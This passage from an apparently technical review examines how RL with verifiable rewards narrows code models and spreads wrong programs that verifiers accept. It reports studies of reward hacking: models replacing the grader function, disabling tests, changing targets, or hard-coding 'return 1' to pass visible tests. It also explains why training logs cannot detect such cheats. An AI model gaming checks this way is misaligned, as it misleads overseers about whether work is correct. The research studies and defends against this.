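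When groups are small, chance also affects which correct program gains probability. In a group of eight, the example policy writes `max(xs)` 2.4 times on average and the sorting program 1.6 times, but a particular group might contain three copies of `max(xs)`, one of the sorting program and four wrong programs. Each correct program then has an advantage of 1. With a step size of $\eta$, the log-ratio of the two programs' probabilities changes by $\eta(3 - 1)$. If $\eta$ is 0.01, the ratio moves from 1.50 to 1.53, and later groups can easily undo the change. If $\eta$ is 0.5, one group raises the ratio to 4.1, and the next group will probably contain even more copies of `max(xs)`.

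Training can collapse onto one correct program by chance, even when all the correct programs start out equally likely. Lochab and colleagues trained a small softmax policy with three correct outputs and gave each the same starting probability. GRPO amplified whichever output happened to appear most often in the first samples, until the policy had collapsed onto it. They compare the process to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a coloured ball and puts it back with more balls of that colour, so a few early draws of one colour can make it dominate.

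Rare correct programs also miss out on reinforcement because they are seldom sampled. A correct program with a probability of 1% appears in only 7.7% of groups of eight, and in all other groups it gets no reinforcement while other correct programs do. Lochab and colleagues place the risk well below a probability of $1/K$, where $K$ is the group size, and call the loss irreversible. That is slightly too strong, since a rare program still gets a full-sized advantage whenever it appears, and a language model's programs share parameters, so reinforcing one can raise the probability of another. Their proof that the ratios keep growing also treats the advantage of an accepted program as fixed. The advantage actually shrinks as the pass rate rises and disappears when the whole group passes, so the result best describes the middle of training, when groups contain both passing and failing programs.

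Sampling noise can narrow a policy without any feedback loop. Huang and colleagues study a model that trains on its own samples and gives every one of them a reward of 1. Such a step leaves the policy unchanged on average, but the noise still tends to lower its entropy. For example, if a policy splits its probability 50–50 between two programs, a noisy step might move it to 60–40 or 40–60 with equal chance. Either move lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.673, and over many steps these losses add up. Huang and colleagues saw entropy fall even when they gave every sample a reward of −1, which should spread the policy out because it penalises common outputs most often. In their reinforcement learning runs, entropy fell more slowly when the estimates of the advantage were less noisy.

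None of these mechanisms depends on the accepted programs being correct.

### Entropy collapse

Researchers usually notice the narrowing as entropy collapse, a steep fall in the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics and traced the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages (*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*). This fits the feedback loop, since accepted answers tend to contain tokens that the model already favoured.

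Clipping also contributes to this concentration. GRPO's usual setting removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20% before the trainer collects new samples. A token at 80% can still climb to 96%, but one at 1% can only reach 1.2%. Raising the limit to 28% prevented the collapse in Jin and colleagues' runs. Making more updates from each batch of samples, another way of taking larger steps, sped up the collapse under the usual setting, as did using less varied training data.

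A fall in entropy needs the same caution as any fall in variety, since fewer mistakes can cause it. Huang and colleagues split the entropy of whole outputs into three parts:

$$H(\pi) = h(V) + V\,H_{+} + (1 - V)\,H_{-}.$$

Here $h(V)$ is the entropy of passing or failing, $H_{+}$ is the entropy among accepted outputs, and $H_{-}$ is the entropy among rejected ones. Wrong programs usually outnumber correct ones, so $H_{-}$ tends to be larger. For example, with two equally likely correct programs and a hundred equally likely wrong ones, the entropy falls from 3.34 to 1.41 if the pass rate rises from 50% to 90% and nothing else changes, although the two correct programs remain equally likely.

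Results on the one code benchmark in Jin and colleagues' study support this caution. After training on mathematics alone, models with lower entropy had higher average scores on LiveCodeBench (correlation −0.89), but the correlation between entropy and pass@64 was only −0.19. However, the model could improve without collapse. When Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus.

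### What a KL penalty preserves

The traditional safeguard is the KL penalty. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the reference model, the trainer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has a single best policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one program by the formula for another gives

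$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

When two accepted programs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so their odds under the best policy are the same as under the reference. If the example policy is the reference and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy almost never writes a wrong program. It writes `max(xs)` about 60% of the time and the sorting program about 40%, which keeps their ratio at 1.5.

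GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that the objective's optimum is usually a narrow distribution. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the odds of a program that earns 1 against one that earns 0.99 are about 22,000 times what they are in the reference model. A tiny bonus for shorter or faster code could therefore remove every alternative. When rewards are equal, the optimum inherits the reference model's bias. If the reference writes `max(xs)` a thousand times for every recursive solution, so does the best policy. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering $\beta$ does not make the recursive solution relatively more common.

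The title overstates the result for equal rewards, where the optimum is exactly as lopsided as the reference. The feedback loop, by contrast, makes the policy more lopsided than it was. A penalty that worked as intended would prevent that extra concentration, but it could not add variety that the reference lacked.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but reaches the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because if the reference gives every answer some probability, the best policy does too. Both conclusions are valid because they use different meanings of collapse. A softmax gives every possible program a probability above zero, so the practical concern is that correct programs become too rare to sample. A correct program with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a hundred samples.

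In practice, training may not reach this optimum. Many runs, including Tan's first and those of Lochab and colleagues, use no penalty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues explain in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) that even when GRPO includes one, it does not quite optimise the stated objective. The trainer estimates the divergence from samples and adds the estimate to the loss. Automatic differentiation then does not account for how changing the parameters would change which samples the policy draws, so the gradient is biased. Moving a simpler estimate into the reward removed the bias when the samples came from the current policy, and the resulting models did better in tests that were mainly on mathematics.

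### Objectives that reward or protect variety

If every correct program earns the same reward and the KL penalty only preserves their relative odds under the reference model, an obvious response is to change the objective. People were trying this before the term RLVR existed. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn, 2023) proposed an advantage that gives each action a finite amount of reinforcement instead of rewarding it again at every visit. The resulting policy did not collapse, but it was unclear whether it would converge.

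GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and adjust the rewards. Under the formula above, two programs are equally likely at the optimum when $r + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for both. Their method picks a good sample that has high probability under the reference model and raises the rewards of other good samples until their sums match. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, the sorting program's reward would be about 1.04 instead of 1. They report more variety with no loss of quality for language models and for models that design molecules.

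Lochab and colleagues aim for a policy that is uniform over correct answers. Their objective is

$$\log V - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, q),$$

where $q$ is the policy's distribution among accepted answers, $u$ is the uniform one, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the trainer keeps the total advantage of the accepted rollouts and shifts some of it to the less likely ones. If a group contains one copy of `max(xs)` and one sorting program, a $\tau$ of 0.5 gives them 45% and 55% of the total instead of half each. On five mathematics benchmarks and three models, average pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than with GRPO. Pass@1 was about the same for two models and two points lower for the third.

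It is less clear how well this would work for code. The theory treats each $y$ as a cluster of answers that share a strategy, but the formula for the weights uses the probability of one exact text. A copy of `max(xs)` with an odd variable name is an unlikely text, so it would get a larger share even though it uses the same strategy. The formula would also favour a rare, incorrect program that happens to pass the tests.

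Sinha and colleagues remove the feedback loop by dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group, a correction they call inverse probability scaling. In the group with three copies of `max(xs)`, one sorting program and four wrong programs, each copy of `max(xs)` has its reward divided by 3/8 and receives 2.67. The sorting program has its reward divided by 1/8 and receives 8, so both solutions receive the same total. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean of 2 from each reward, and so reinforces the sorting program more strongly. Under exact flow, the probabilities of the two solutions converge until they are equal.

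In their test closest to programming, a model had to find Boolean programs consistent with a set of observations. The number of valid programs was finite, so they could measure exactly what share the trained model found. GRPO recovered 9.5% of them and the corrected version 60.7%. This is the largest improvement from any of these methods, but the task suits the correction unusually well because it is easy to tell whether two answers are the same. In ordinary code, all eight rollouts may be different texts. Each then has a frequency of 1/8, so the correction increases every reward by the same factor, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the change. To work on Python programs, the method needs a rule that groups programs into solution modes.

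*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual penalty, the reverse KL divergence, with the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. The reverse divergence averages over the policy's own samples, so it penalises the policy little for no longer writing a solution. The forward divergence averages over the reference model's samples. If the reference splits its probability equally between two programs and the policy gradually abandons one, the reverse divergence never exceeds 0.69, whereas the forward divergence grows without limit. Divergences that penalise such omissions heavily are called mass-covering. The paper also tests the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average.

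They applied the new penalties only to prompts that the starting model nearly always solved, using correct answers sampled from it beforehand. On all other prompts the policy was free to change. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in the language SQL, using the BIRD benchmark, and also tested it on a second benchmark, Spider. All figures are percentages:

| Training | BIRD, single answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
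|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |

In Li and colleagues' experiments on BIRD, the run with a reverse KL penalty kept more of its pass@16 than the run without one, and came within a point of the runs with mass-covering penalties. These results cast doubt on their claim that the reverse KL penalty causes much of the lost variety. The mass-covering penalties helped more clearly on Spider, which the model had not trained on. Some of the benefit may come from rehearsing old correct answers rather than from the choice of divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding a forward KL penalty does not by itself make the optimum cover every solution.

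Huang and colleagues penalise the model only for changing the relative odds of accepted answers, so it can still move probability from wrong answers to right ones. In mathematics training with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary KL penalty and allowed higher accuracy. Like the KL penalty, it only protects variety that the reference model already had.

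### What concentration costs

If a model always writes the same correct program for a task, a user who needs one working program loses nothing unless conditions change. For example, a policy that solves a task by calling one library function 95% of the time will mostly fail if a new version of the library removes that function. Lochab and colleagues prove that if a change can disable any set of up to $s$ correct answers, a policy that spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers keeps the most probability on working ones in the worst case.

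Concentration can also spread from one task to another. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so reinforcing an approach on tasks it already solves may make it try that approach on tasks where it fails. Extra samples then help less. In the SQL results, GRPO raised the accuracy of a single answer by 16 points but lowered pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts, by more than seven points.

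Yue, Chen and colleagues made this pattern famous in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after training on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, according to the summary in Fetanat's *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models could solve more problems when given many attempts. Many readers concluded that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

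Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute that conclusion. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, then pass@$k$ is $1 - (1-p)^k$, and a small increase in $p$ raises it at the rate

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

For $k = 256$, this rate is 256 when $p$ is zero and almost zero when $p$ is 1/8. More training on a problem with $p$ near 1/8 can therefore hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the policy. One success in eight rollouts suggests such a $p$, but it could be luck. If the true $p$ were 1%, pass@256 would be about 92%, which leaves a little room for improvement. Their method accounts for this uncertainty by averaging over the values of $p$ that fit the observed successes.

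In one study, researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 20 passes through the data. Over the last 15 passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely rose, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, a measure of coverage, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. In a related training setup, stopping after five passes recovered much of the lost pass@256 and kept most of the gain in pass@1.

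Falling pass@256 can hide new abilities if the model loses more old problems than it gains new ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. This is suggestive, but a problem that the base model solves once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of defeating it 256 times in a row, so some of these solutions may have been rare rather than new. Their experiment on which problems to train on is more convincing. When they updated the model only on problems with no successes among the eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. When they trained on problems that it already solved more often, pass@256 fell. (Standard GRPO skips groups with no successes, so they used a reward of −1 for each failure, which pushes the model away from its failed attempts.)

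This shows that RLVR need not reduce coverage, at least in mathematics. Whether the extra solutions are new depends partly on the definition of "new". The base model gives every possible answer some probability, so the practical question is whether training lets the model find an answer within a realistic number of attempts.

The evidence for code is more limited. Fetanat cites a different 2025 paper by Liu and others, which reports that long training let a model solve some problems its base model never solved within the tested number of attempts. In Fetanat's own runs, GRPO raised pass@32 on mathematics by 28 to 33 points, so coverage need not fall at moderate $k$. The results for code were inconclusive. Two language models acting as judges already gave the untrained model more than 95% at pass@32, and the gains they reported after training, 0.24 to 1.43 points, were too small to distinguish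 from chance. Test results would normally be more reliable, but Fetanat withheld them for the trained models after finding that the test program had never called HumanEval's checking function and had given credit to code it had not tested.

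## When does training spread a wrong program that the verifier accepts?

The feedback loop that narrows a policy to a few programs depends only on which programs the verifier accepts. If the tests for the largest-number task accept the wrong program `xs[0]`, it earns the same reward as `max(xs)`, and training makes both more probable. Researchers disagree about whether training also changes the ratio between them. Some think it only replaces rejected programs with accepted ones, keeping the accepted programs in the same proportions as in the starting model. Others think wrong programs become a growing share of the accepted ones.

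The false-positive share is the fraction of accepted programs that do not do the task. Suppose a model writes a correct program 10% of the time, an accepted wrong program 5% of the time and a rejected program otherwise. Its false-positive share is one third. If training eliminates the rejected programs and changes nothing else, the model will write a correct program 67% of the time and a wrong one 33% of the time. This selection alone makes the wrong program almost seven times as common, although the false-positive share is still one third. The ideal optimum under a KL penalty is pure selection, because it preserves the odds between equally rewarded programs. Amplification, by contrast, raises the false-positive share.

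### One cheat among eight rollouts

On a hard task, most groups contain no correct program. If one of eight rollouts is a cheat that passes the tests and the other seven fail, the cheat gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.125)/\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 2.65$. Each failed program gets about −0.38, even if it has only one small bug. In a group of $G$ rollouts, a lone accepted program gets $\sqrt{G-1}$, the highest advantage possible with rewards of 1 and 0. If one of the other seven programs had been correct, it and the cheat would each have received 1.73, so training reinforces the cheat most strongly when the model has found no correct program.

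Reducing the cheat's reward may not help. If a cheat has a reward of 0.25 and every other program in the group fails, its advantage is still 2.65, the same as for a lone program that only built in Tan's first run. The reduction matters only when the group also contains a correct program. With one correct program, one cheat at 0.25 and six failures, the correct program's advantage is 2.56 and the cheat's is 0.28. A penalty discourages a lone cheat only if it lowers the cheat's reward below that of a failure.

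### Random errors and persistent ones

Several theories predict that training will survive a faulty verifier. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, assume that the verifier accepts a fixed fraction of correct programs (the true-positive rate, TPR) and a fixed fraction of wrong ones (the false-positive rate, FPR). The outcome then depends on the difference,

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

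On average, a correct program's advantage exceeds a wrong program's by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore eliminates wrong programs if $J$ is positive, although verifier errors slow this down, and makes them dominant if $J$ is negative. Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial verifier errors. As predicted, its accuracy rose when $J$ was above roughly zero and fell when $J$ was below that.

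In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and sometimes reversed every test result in a group, which flips the sign of each advantage. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, the average advantage is $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times its error-free value, so at 20% it shrinks to 60% of that value but keeps the correct sign. At every rate they tried up to 20%, the average test score late in training was within one point of the error-free run's 89.0%, though the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of almost three points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

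These results depend on the verifier's errors averaging out. In both studies, whether the verifier misjudges a program is random each time, and Plesner and colleagues point out that their experiments do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots. Test suites have such blind spots. For example, the three tests for the largest-number task accept `xs[0]` every time. A suite can reject nearly all wrong programs, and so have a $J$ close to 1, while still giving `xs[0]` the same reward as `max(xs)`. When two programs for one task get the same reward, the feedback loop favours whichever the policy already writes more often, and that may be the wrong one.

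In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier built to accept both correct answers and any answer containing a chosen word. With an accurate verifier, both models went from about 20% correct to 90%. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy rose but levelled off early, because the models learned to open with the word and could earn full reward without improving their arithmetic. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models started writing Python-like code, which they could not run, and inventing its output.

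The outcome of these runs depended on how often the starting model produced the rewarded pattern and whether answers with that pattern were better or worse than average. A pattern associated with wrong answers led to collapse if it was common at the start, but usually faded if it was rare, because training on correct answers made it less frequent before it could spread.

The verifier's error rate at the start of training poorly predicted how well the models turned out. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, the verifier made fewer errors than when they accepted them on both sides, yet the models ended up worse. The models seem to have learned from the one-sided errors to give answers that were too high or too low.

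### Training on a leaky test suite

The best evidence for selection comes from a test suite that people use. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks, changing only the tests used for the reward. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used the automatically generated MBPP+ tests, about 105 per task. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and preregistered the main analyses before seeing the data.

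On tasks outside the training set, the version trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. This met the preregistered standard of ruling out a 1.5-point loss. The result offers only limited reassurance about weak tests, because neither version improved by more than three points during training, which left little improvement for weak tests to reduce.

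The training rewards differed much more. The model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward, some of it for programs that failed the extra tests. The share of these false positives among rewarded rollouts was close to its long-run level from the first steps. It was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within chance.

Zhang used written rules to check all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The interval around that figure is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster in particular tasks. The other programs failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an input that the task did not allow, or a time limit. The estimate implies that roughly one in fourteen of all rewarded programs had a real bug that the original tests missed.

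Zhang could predict which tasks would produce the most false positives. Before training, Zhang audited each task by drawing 16 programs from the starting model and recording what fraction of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This fraction had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the task's false-positive share during training. On tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

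The errors themselves also predated training. Zhang took eleven wrong outputs that kept recurring in the three model families studied and sampled the untrained models again. Among programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, nine of the eleven outputs were at least as common before training as after it. Nor did the wrong programs settle into a template. For the task with the largest lasting supply of them, all 55 confirmed-wrong programs were different. (They were different as texts, at least, which is a weak test of variety.)

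Training could have amplified these errors. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to suspect code. Yet the share of such programs stayed flat, as it did in new 800-step runs with two other small models, although one of those new experiments could have missed a rise of about four percentage points.

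These were ordinary bugs in short programs, and each one earned reward only on its own task. Zhang searched for signs of deliberate hacking and found none. The result therefore provides little evidence about a cheat that works on every task, or about larger models trained for longer.

### A grader that the model could replace

Another experiment did include a cheat that worked on every problem. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A flaw in the environment let the submitted code replace the function that graded it. The prompt mentioned this function by name but not that it could be replaced.

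Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. With 16 rollouts per group, about one group in seventy would have contained an attempt. But a hack that was the only accepted program in its group would have had an advantage of about 3.9, ignoring a small reward for formatting. Hacking rose sharply after roughly 80 to 100 steps. By step 200, about 79% of answers to the evaluation problems passed only because they had replaced the grader. In the same training without the flaw that allowed this, the rate stayed at about zero.

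Selection could still explain part of this rise. If the model never solves a problem, the hack is the only program the verifier accepts, and pure selection will end with nothing else. But the replacement also spread among correct answers, which selection cannot easily explain and which is strong evidence of amplification. About 14% of the trained model's answers both solved the problem and replaced the grader, while only 7% of all answers left the grader alone, so at least two thirds of the correct answers included a replacement they did not need. Correct answers earned the same reward with or without the replacement, so pure selection would have kept it as rare among them as it was at the start.

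The researchers tried to stop the hacking, first with a detector that had access to the true test results. Penalising every detected hack held the hacking rate at about 0%, while discarding detected hacks, so that they had no effect on training, left it at 0.9%. Discarding worked less well because correct answers that also replaced the grader stayed in the training data and earned reward, which preserved the habit of replacing it. A penalty also makes the hack less likely each time it appears. Surprisingly, both methods produced models that solved more problems than the model trained without the flaw, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

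Less accurate detectors gave mixed results. With a simulated accuracy of 90%, the hacking rate averaged 15% because penalties failed to stop hacking in one run. A classifier that read the model's internal activations was only 80% accurate during training, yet penalties based on it kept hacking at 0%, so some detector mistakes evidently matter more than others. Detectors that flag legitimate programs also cause the model to learn less about programming.

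The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which permits the hack in the prompt during training and removes that permission afterwards. Some runs ended with little hacking, but in others the model learned the hack almost completely.

### What the starting model brings

Models do not always learn to exploit a loophole in the verifier. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. In this environment, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the exploitable verifier's reward and a secure verifier's reward grew only a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks behind that gap were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that weak tests missed.

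Ordinary training on code teaches little hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested two models on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, where the tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by cheating. After standard reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the models cheated 0.5% and 6.4% of the time. After training that rewarded hacks, they cheated 52% and 13% of the time.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing factor in the training that comes before reinforcement learning. In their task, the model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It returns a solution file and a test file, and it can edit both. For example, it can make the test always pass, or change the target to a number it has already reached. The researchers can always check whether the solution is right, so they can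 count hacks exactly.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned models on 15,599 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every answer that passed the test, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of those answers, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, however, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at between 80% and 90%, and both exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning, but its rate stayed near zero.

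Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the cheating examples caused this by fixing the fine-tuning set at 2,000 answers and varying only how many were cheats. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time whether the proportion of cheats was 5%, 10% or 20%, though hacking started sooner with more cheats. The proportion had a larger effect on the final rate for Qwen2.5-3B, which reached about 19% with the lowest proportion and roughly 50% with the higher ones.

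They also affected which cheat the model used. Almost every hack by the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct disabled the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target every time. Khalifa and colleagues say the fine-tuned model collapsed onto one response, partly because it hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most probable token and 85.0% when it sampled more freely. The uniformity of its hacks is better evidence, but by that standard the model without fine-tuning had also narrowed to a single method.

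The habit carried over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests and had another language model judge which passing programs were hacks. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hack rate rose from 3% before training to 38% after. One task asked for the largest number that divides $n$ and is smaller than $n$. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The model wrote `return 1` and explained in a comment that this was to make the test pass. The judge was supposed to ignore programs with ordinary bugs, which can also pass weak tests, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

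Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best: hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved the most tasks, about 78%. Cutting the reward for a detected hack to between 0.25 and 0.75 kept hacking below 20% and let the model continue to improve, with larger cuts working better. Warnings in the prompt stopped the hacking faster but made the model worse at solving the tasks, and with the stricter warning it stopped solving them altogether.

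These results partly fit with selection, since the behaviour was usually present, if only rarely, before reinforcement learning. But hacking rose from almost nothing to 96%, far more than selection among accepted answers would produce in a model that could already solve many of the tasks. As hacking spread, some models stopped producing correct solutions that they had found earlier.

### When many tasks accept the same wrong answer

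Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest how both accounts could be right. When a wrong program passes on one prompt, training makes it more probable on that prompt and often on others, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on prompts where the program fails makes it less probable again. Whether it spreads therefore depends on how many prompts it passes on.

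In the simplest case, the wrong answer is equally probable on every prompt, and a change on one prompt carries over equally to all the others. Let $u$ be the fraction of prompts that accept the answer, which Li and colleagues call its universality, and let $V$ be the policy's pass rate. Without division by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is $1 - V$ where it passes and $-V$ where it fails. The total push is then proportional to

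$$u(1 - V) - (1 - u)V = u - V.$$

A wrong answer spreads if the fraction of prompts on which it passes, $u$, is larger than the policy's pass rate. Suppose there are 64 prompts and the policy's pass rate is 50%. Training makes an answer that passes on 48 of them ($u = 0.75$) more likely, and one that passes on 16 ($u = 0.25$) less likely. If the pass rate later reaches 90%, training makes both less likely. The same wrong answer can therefore spread early in training and become less common later, but training never makes an answer less likely if it passes on every prompt.

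The actual rule is more complicated because prompts differ. It depends on how much of the model's probability for the wrong answer falls on prompts where the verifier accepts it, with more weight on prompts whose updates strongly affect each other. Li and colleagues also found other effects of shared parameters that were about as large, so the formula suggests a direction but does not predict exactly where the switch occurs.

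An experiment tested the idea on single-digit multiplication, with 64 problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 and 100 possible two-digit answers. The model had only about 100,000 parameters, so the probability of every answer could be computed exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The conditions ranged from every problem having its own wrong answer to all 64 sharing the same one. The verifier had the same number of errors in every condition.

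The hack fraction, the false-positive share averaged over problems, was 0.128 before reinforcement learning. It fell to 0.025 when each problem had a different wrong answer, with accuracy at 97.4%, but rose to 0.160 when all problems shared the same wrong answer, with accuracy at 84.0%.

The rise to 0.160 is weak evidence of amplification, because it is an average of ten runs with a standard error of 0.050, and the median run ended at 0.11, below the starting value. With steps three times as large, the shared wrong answer spread in all ten runs and the hack fraction rose by 0.60 on average, while the separate wrong answers still declined. With the two largest step sizes, the separate ones spread too. The evidence is stronger that hacking increases when more problems share the wrong answer, which happened at every step size where training converged. In a version with GRPO and groups of eight,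 the hack fraction fell by about 0.10 when the fewest problems shared the wrong answer and rose by 0.66 when the most did.

Li and colleagues tested whether shared parameters were responsible by giving each problem its own copy of the model. The relationship between sharing and hacking then almost vanished. This control is convincing because the copies had the same architecture and starting parameters.

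The effect also changes which verifier errors are worth fixing. Li and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one shared by all problems and one specific to that problem. Removing either kind eliminated 64 errors. Removing the shared answer left the model more accurate than removing the problem-specific ones, by 38 points with the larger step size and 8 points with the smaller.

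Differences in universality, meaning how many tasks a cheat works on, would explain much of the disagreement between studies. In Zhang's experiment each bug passed on its own task, whereas replacing the grader or disabling the test worked on every task. But nobody has measured universality in those studies, and Li and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis. It also fits imperfectly, because Zhang's false-positive share stayed flat, while the multiplication results suggest that it should have fallen. Nor is universality enough for a cheat to spread, since six of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* did not adopt a cheat that worked on every task. A policy first has to sample the cheat often enough for training to reinforce it.

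The hypothesis applies to templates such as "return 0", which passed on Tan's cowbell task. When a model can hardly write Dafny, its pass rate is close to zero, so a template can gain probability by passing on only a small fraction of tasks. Under the simple formula, a template that passes on 5% of tasks gains probability on net when the model's pass rate is 2%. As honest programs improve, this gain should shrink and then become a loss. But the model can see each specification, so it may learn to use the template mainly where it will pass, and the template could then persist even at a high pass rate. This is an inference from multiplication, and nobody has yet tested it on code.

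### What training records cannot reveal

A developer who suspects that a cheat is spreading will probably look at the training logs first. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the logs cannot settle the matter. They first work out when the false-positive share $q$ grows. Let $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make cheats, correct programs and rejected programs more probable. Under exact gradient flow, the share grows if and only if

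$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so cheating can reinforce itself. The first term can strengthen or oppose this effect, and is positive if the changes that favour correct programs over rejected ones also favour cheats over correct programs.

A developer cannot calculate from the logs whether training will spread a wrong program, because the logs don't show which accepted programs are wrong. With the same model, prompts and tests, the verifier would give the same verdicts whether all the accepted programs were correct or some were wrong, so training would produce the same rewards, gradients and probabilities. No monitor that uses only these records can distinguish the two cases, and more logging would not help. For the same reason, no correction based only on the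 records can guarantee fewer wrong programs without also risking the loss of correct ones.

Reading the programs can still reveal cheats, despite the theorem. A person who sees `xs[0]` and knows that the task is to find the largest number has information that the verifier did not supply. Stronger tests, such as those in Zhang's audit, also provide such information. By the theorem, reward curves and similar measures are not enough on their own, because a curve can look the same whether cheats or correct programs make it rise.

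Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint always passed. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct.

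They then audited accepted answers for correctness and used the results to train against the cheats, adjusting each update so that it did not slow the rise in acceptance. The final answers were 97.2% correct when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% correct when a random quarter were. Partial auditing worked so well partly because all the cheats were alike, so a correction for one applied to the rest. Each audit would help less with scattered bugs, although these may still cluster. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 250 training tasks accounted for about half of the rewarded false positives.

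## What does a fall in program length show?

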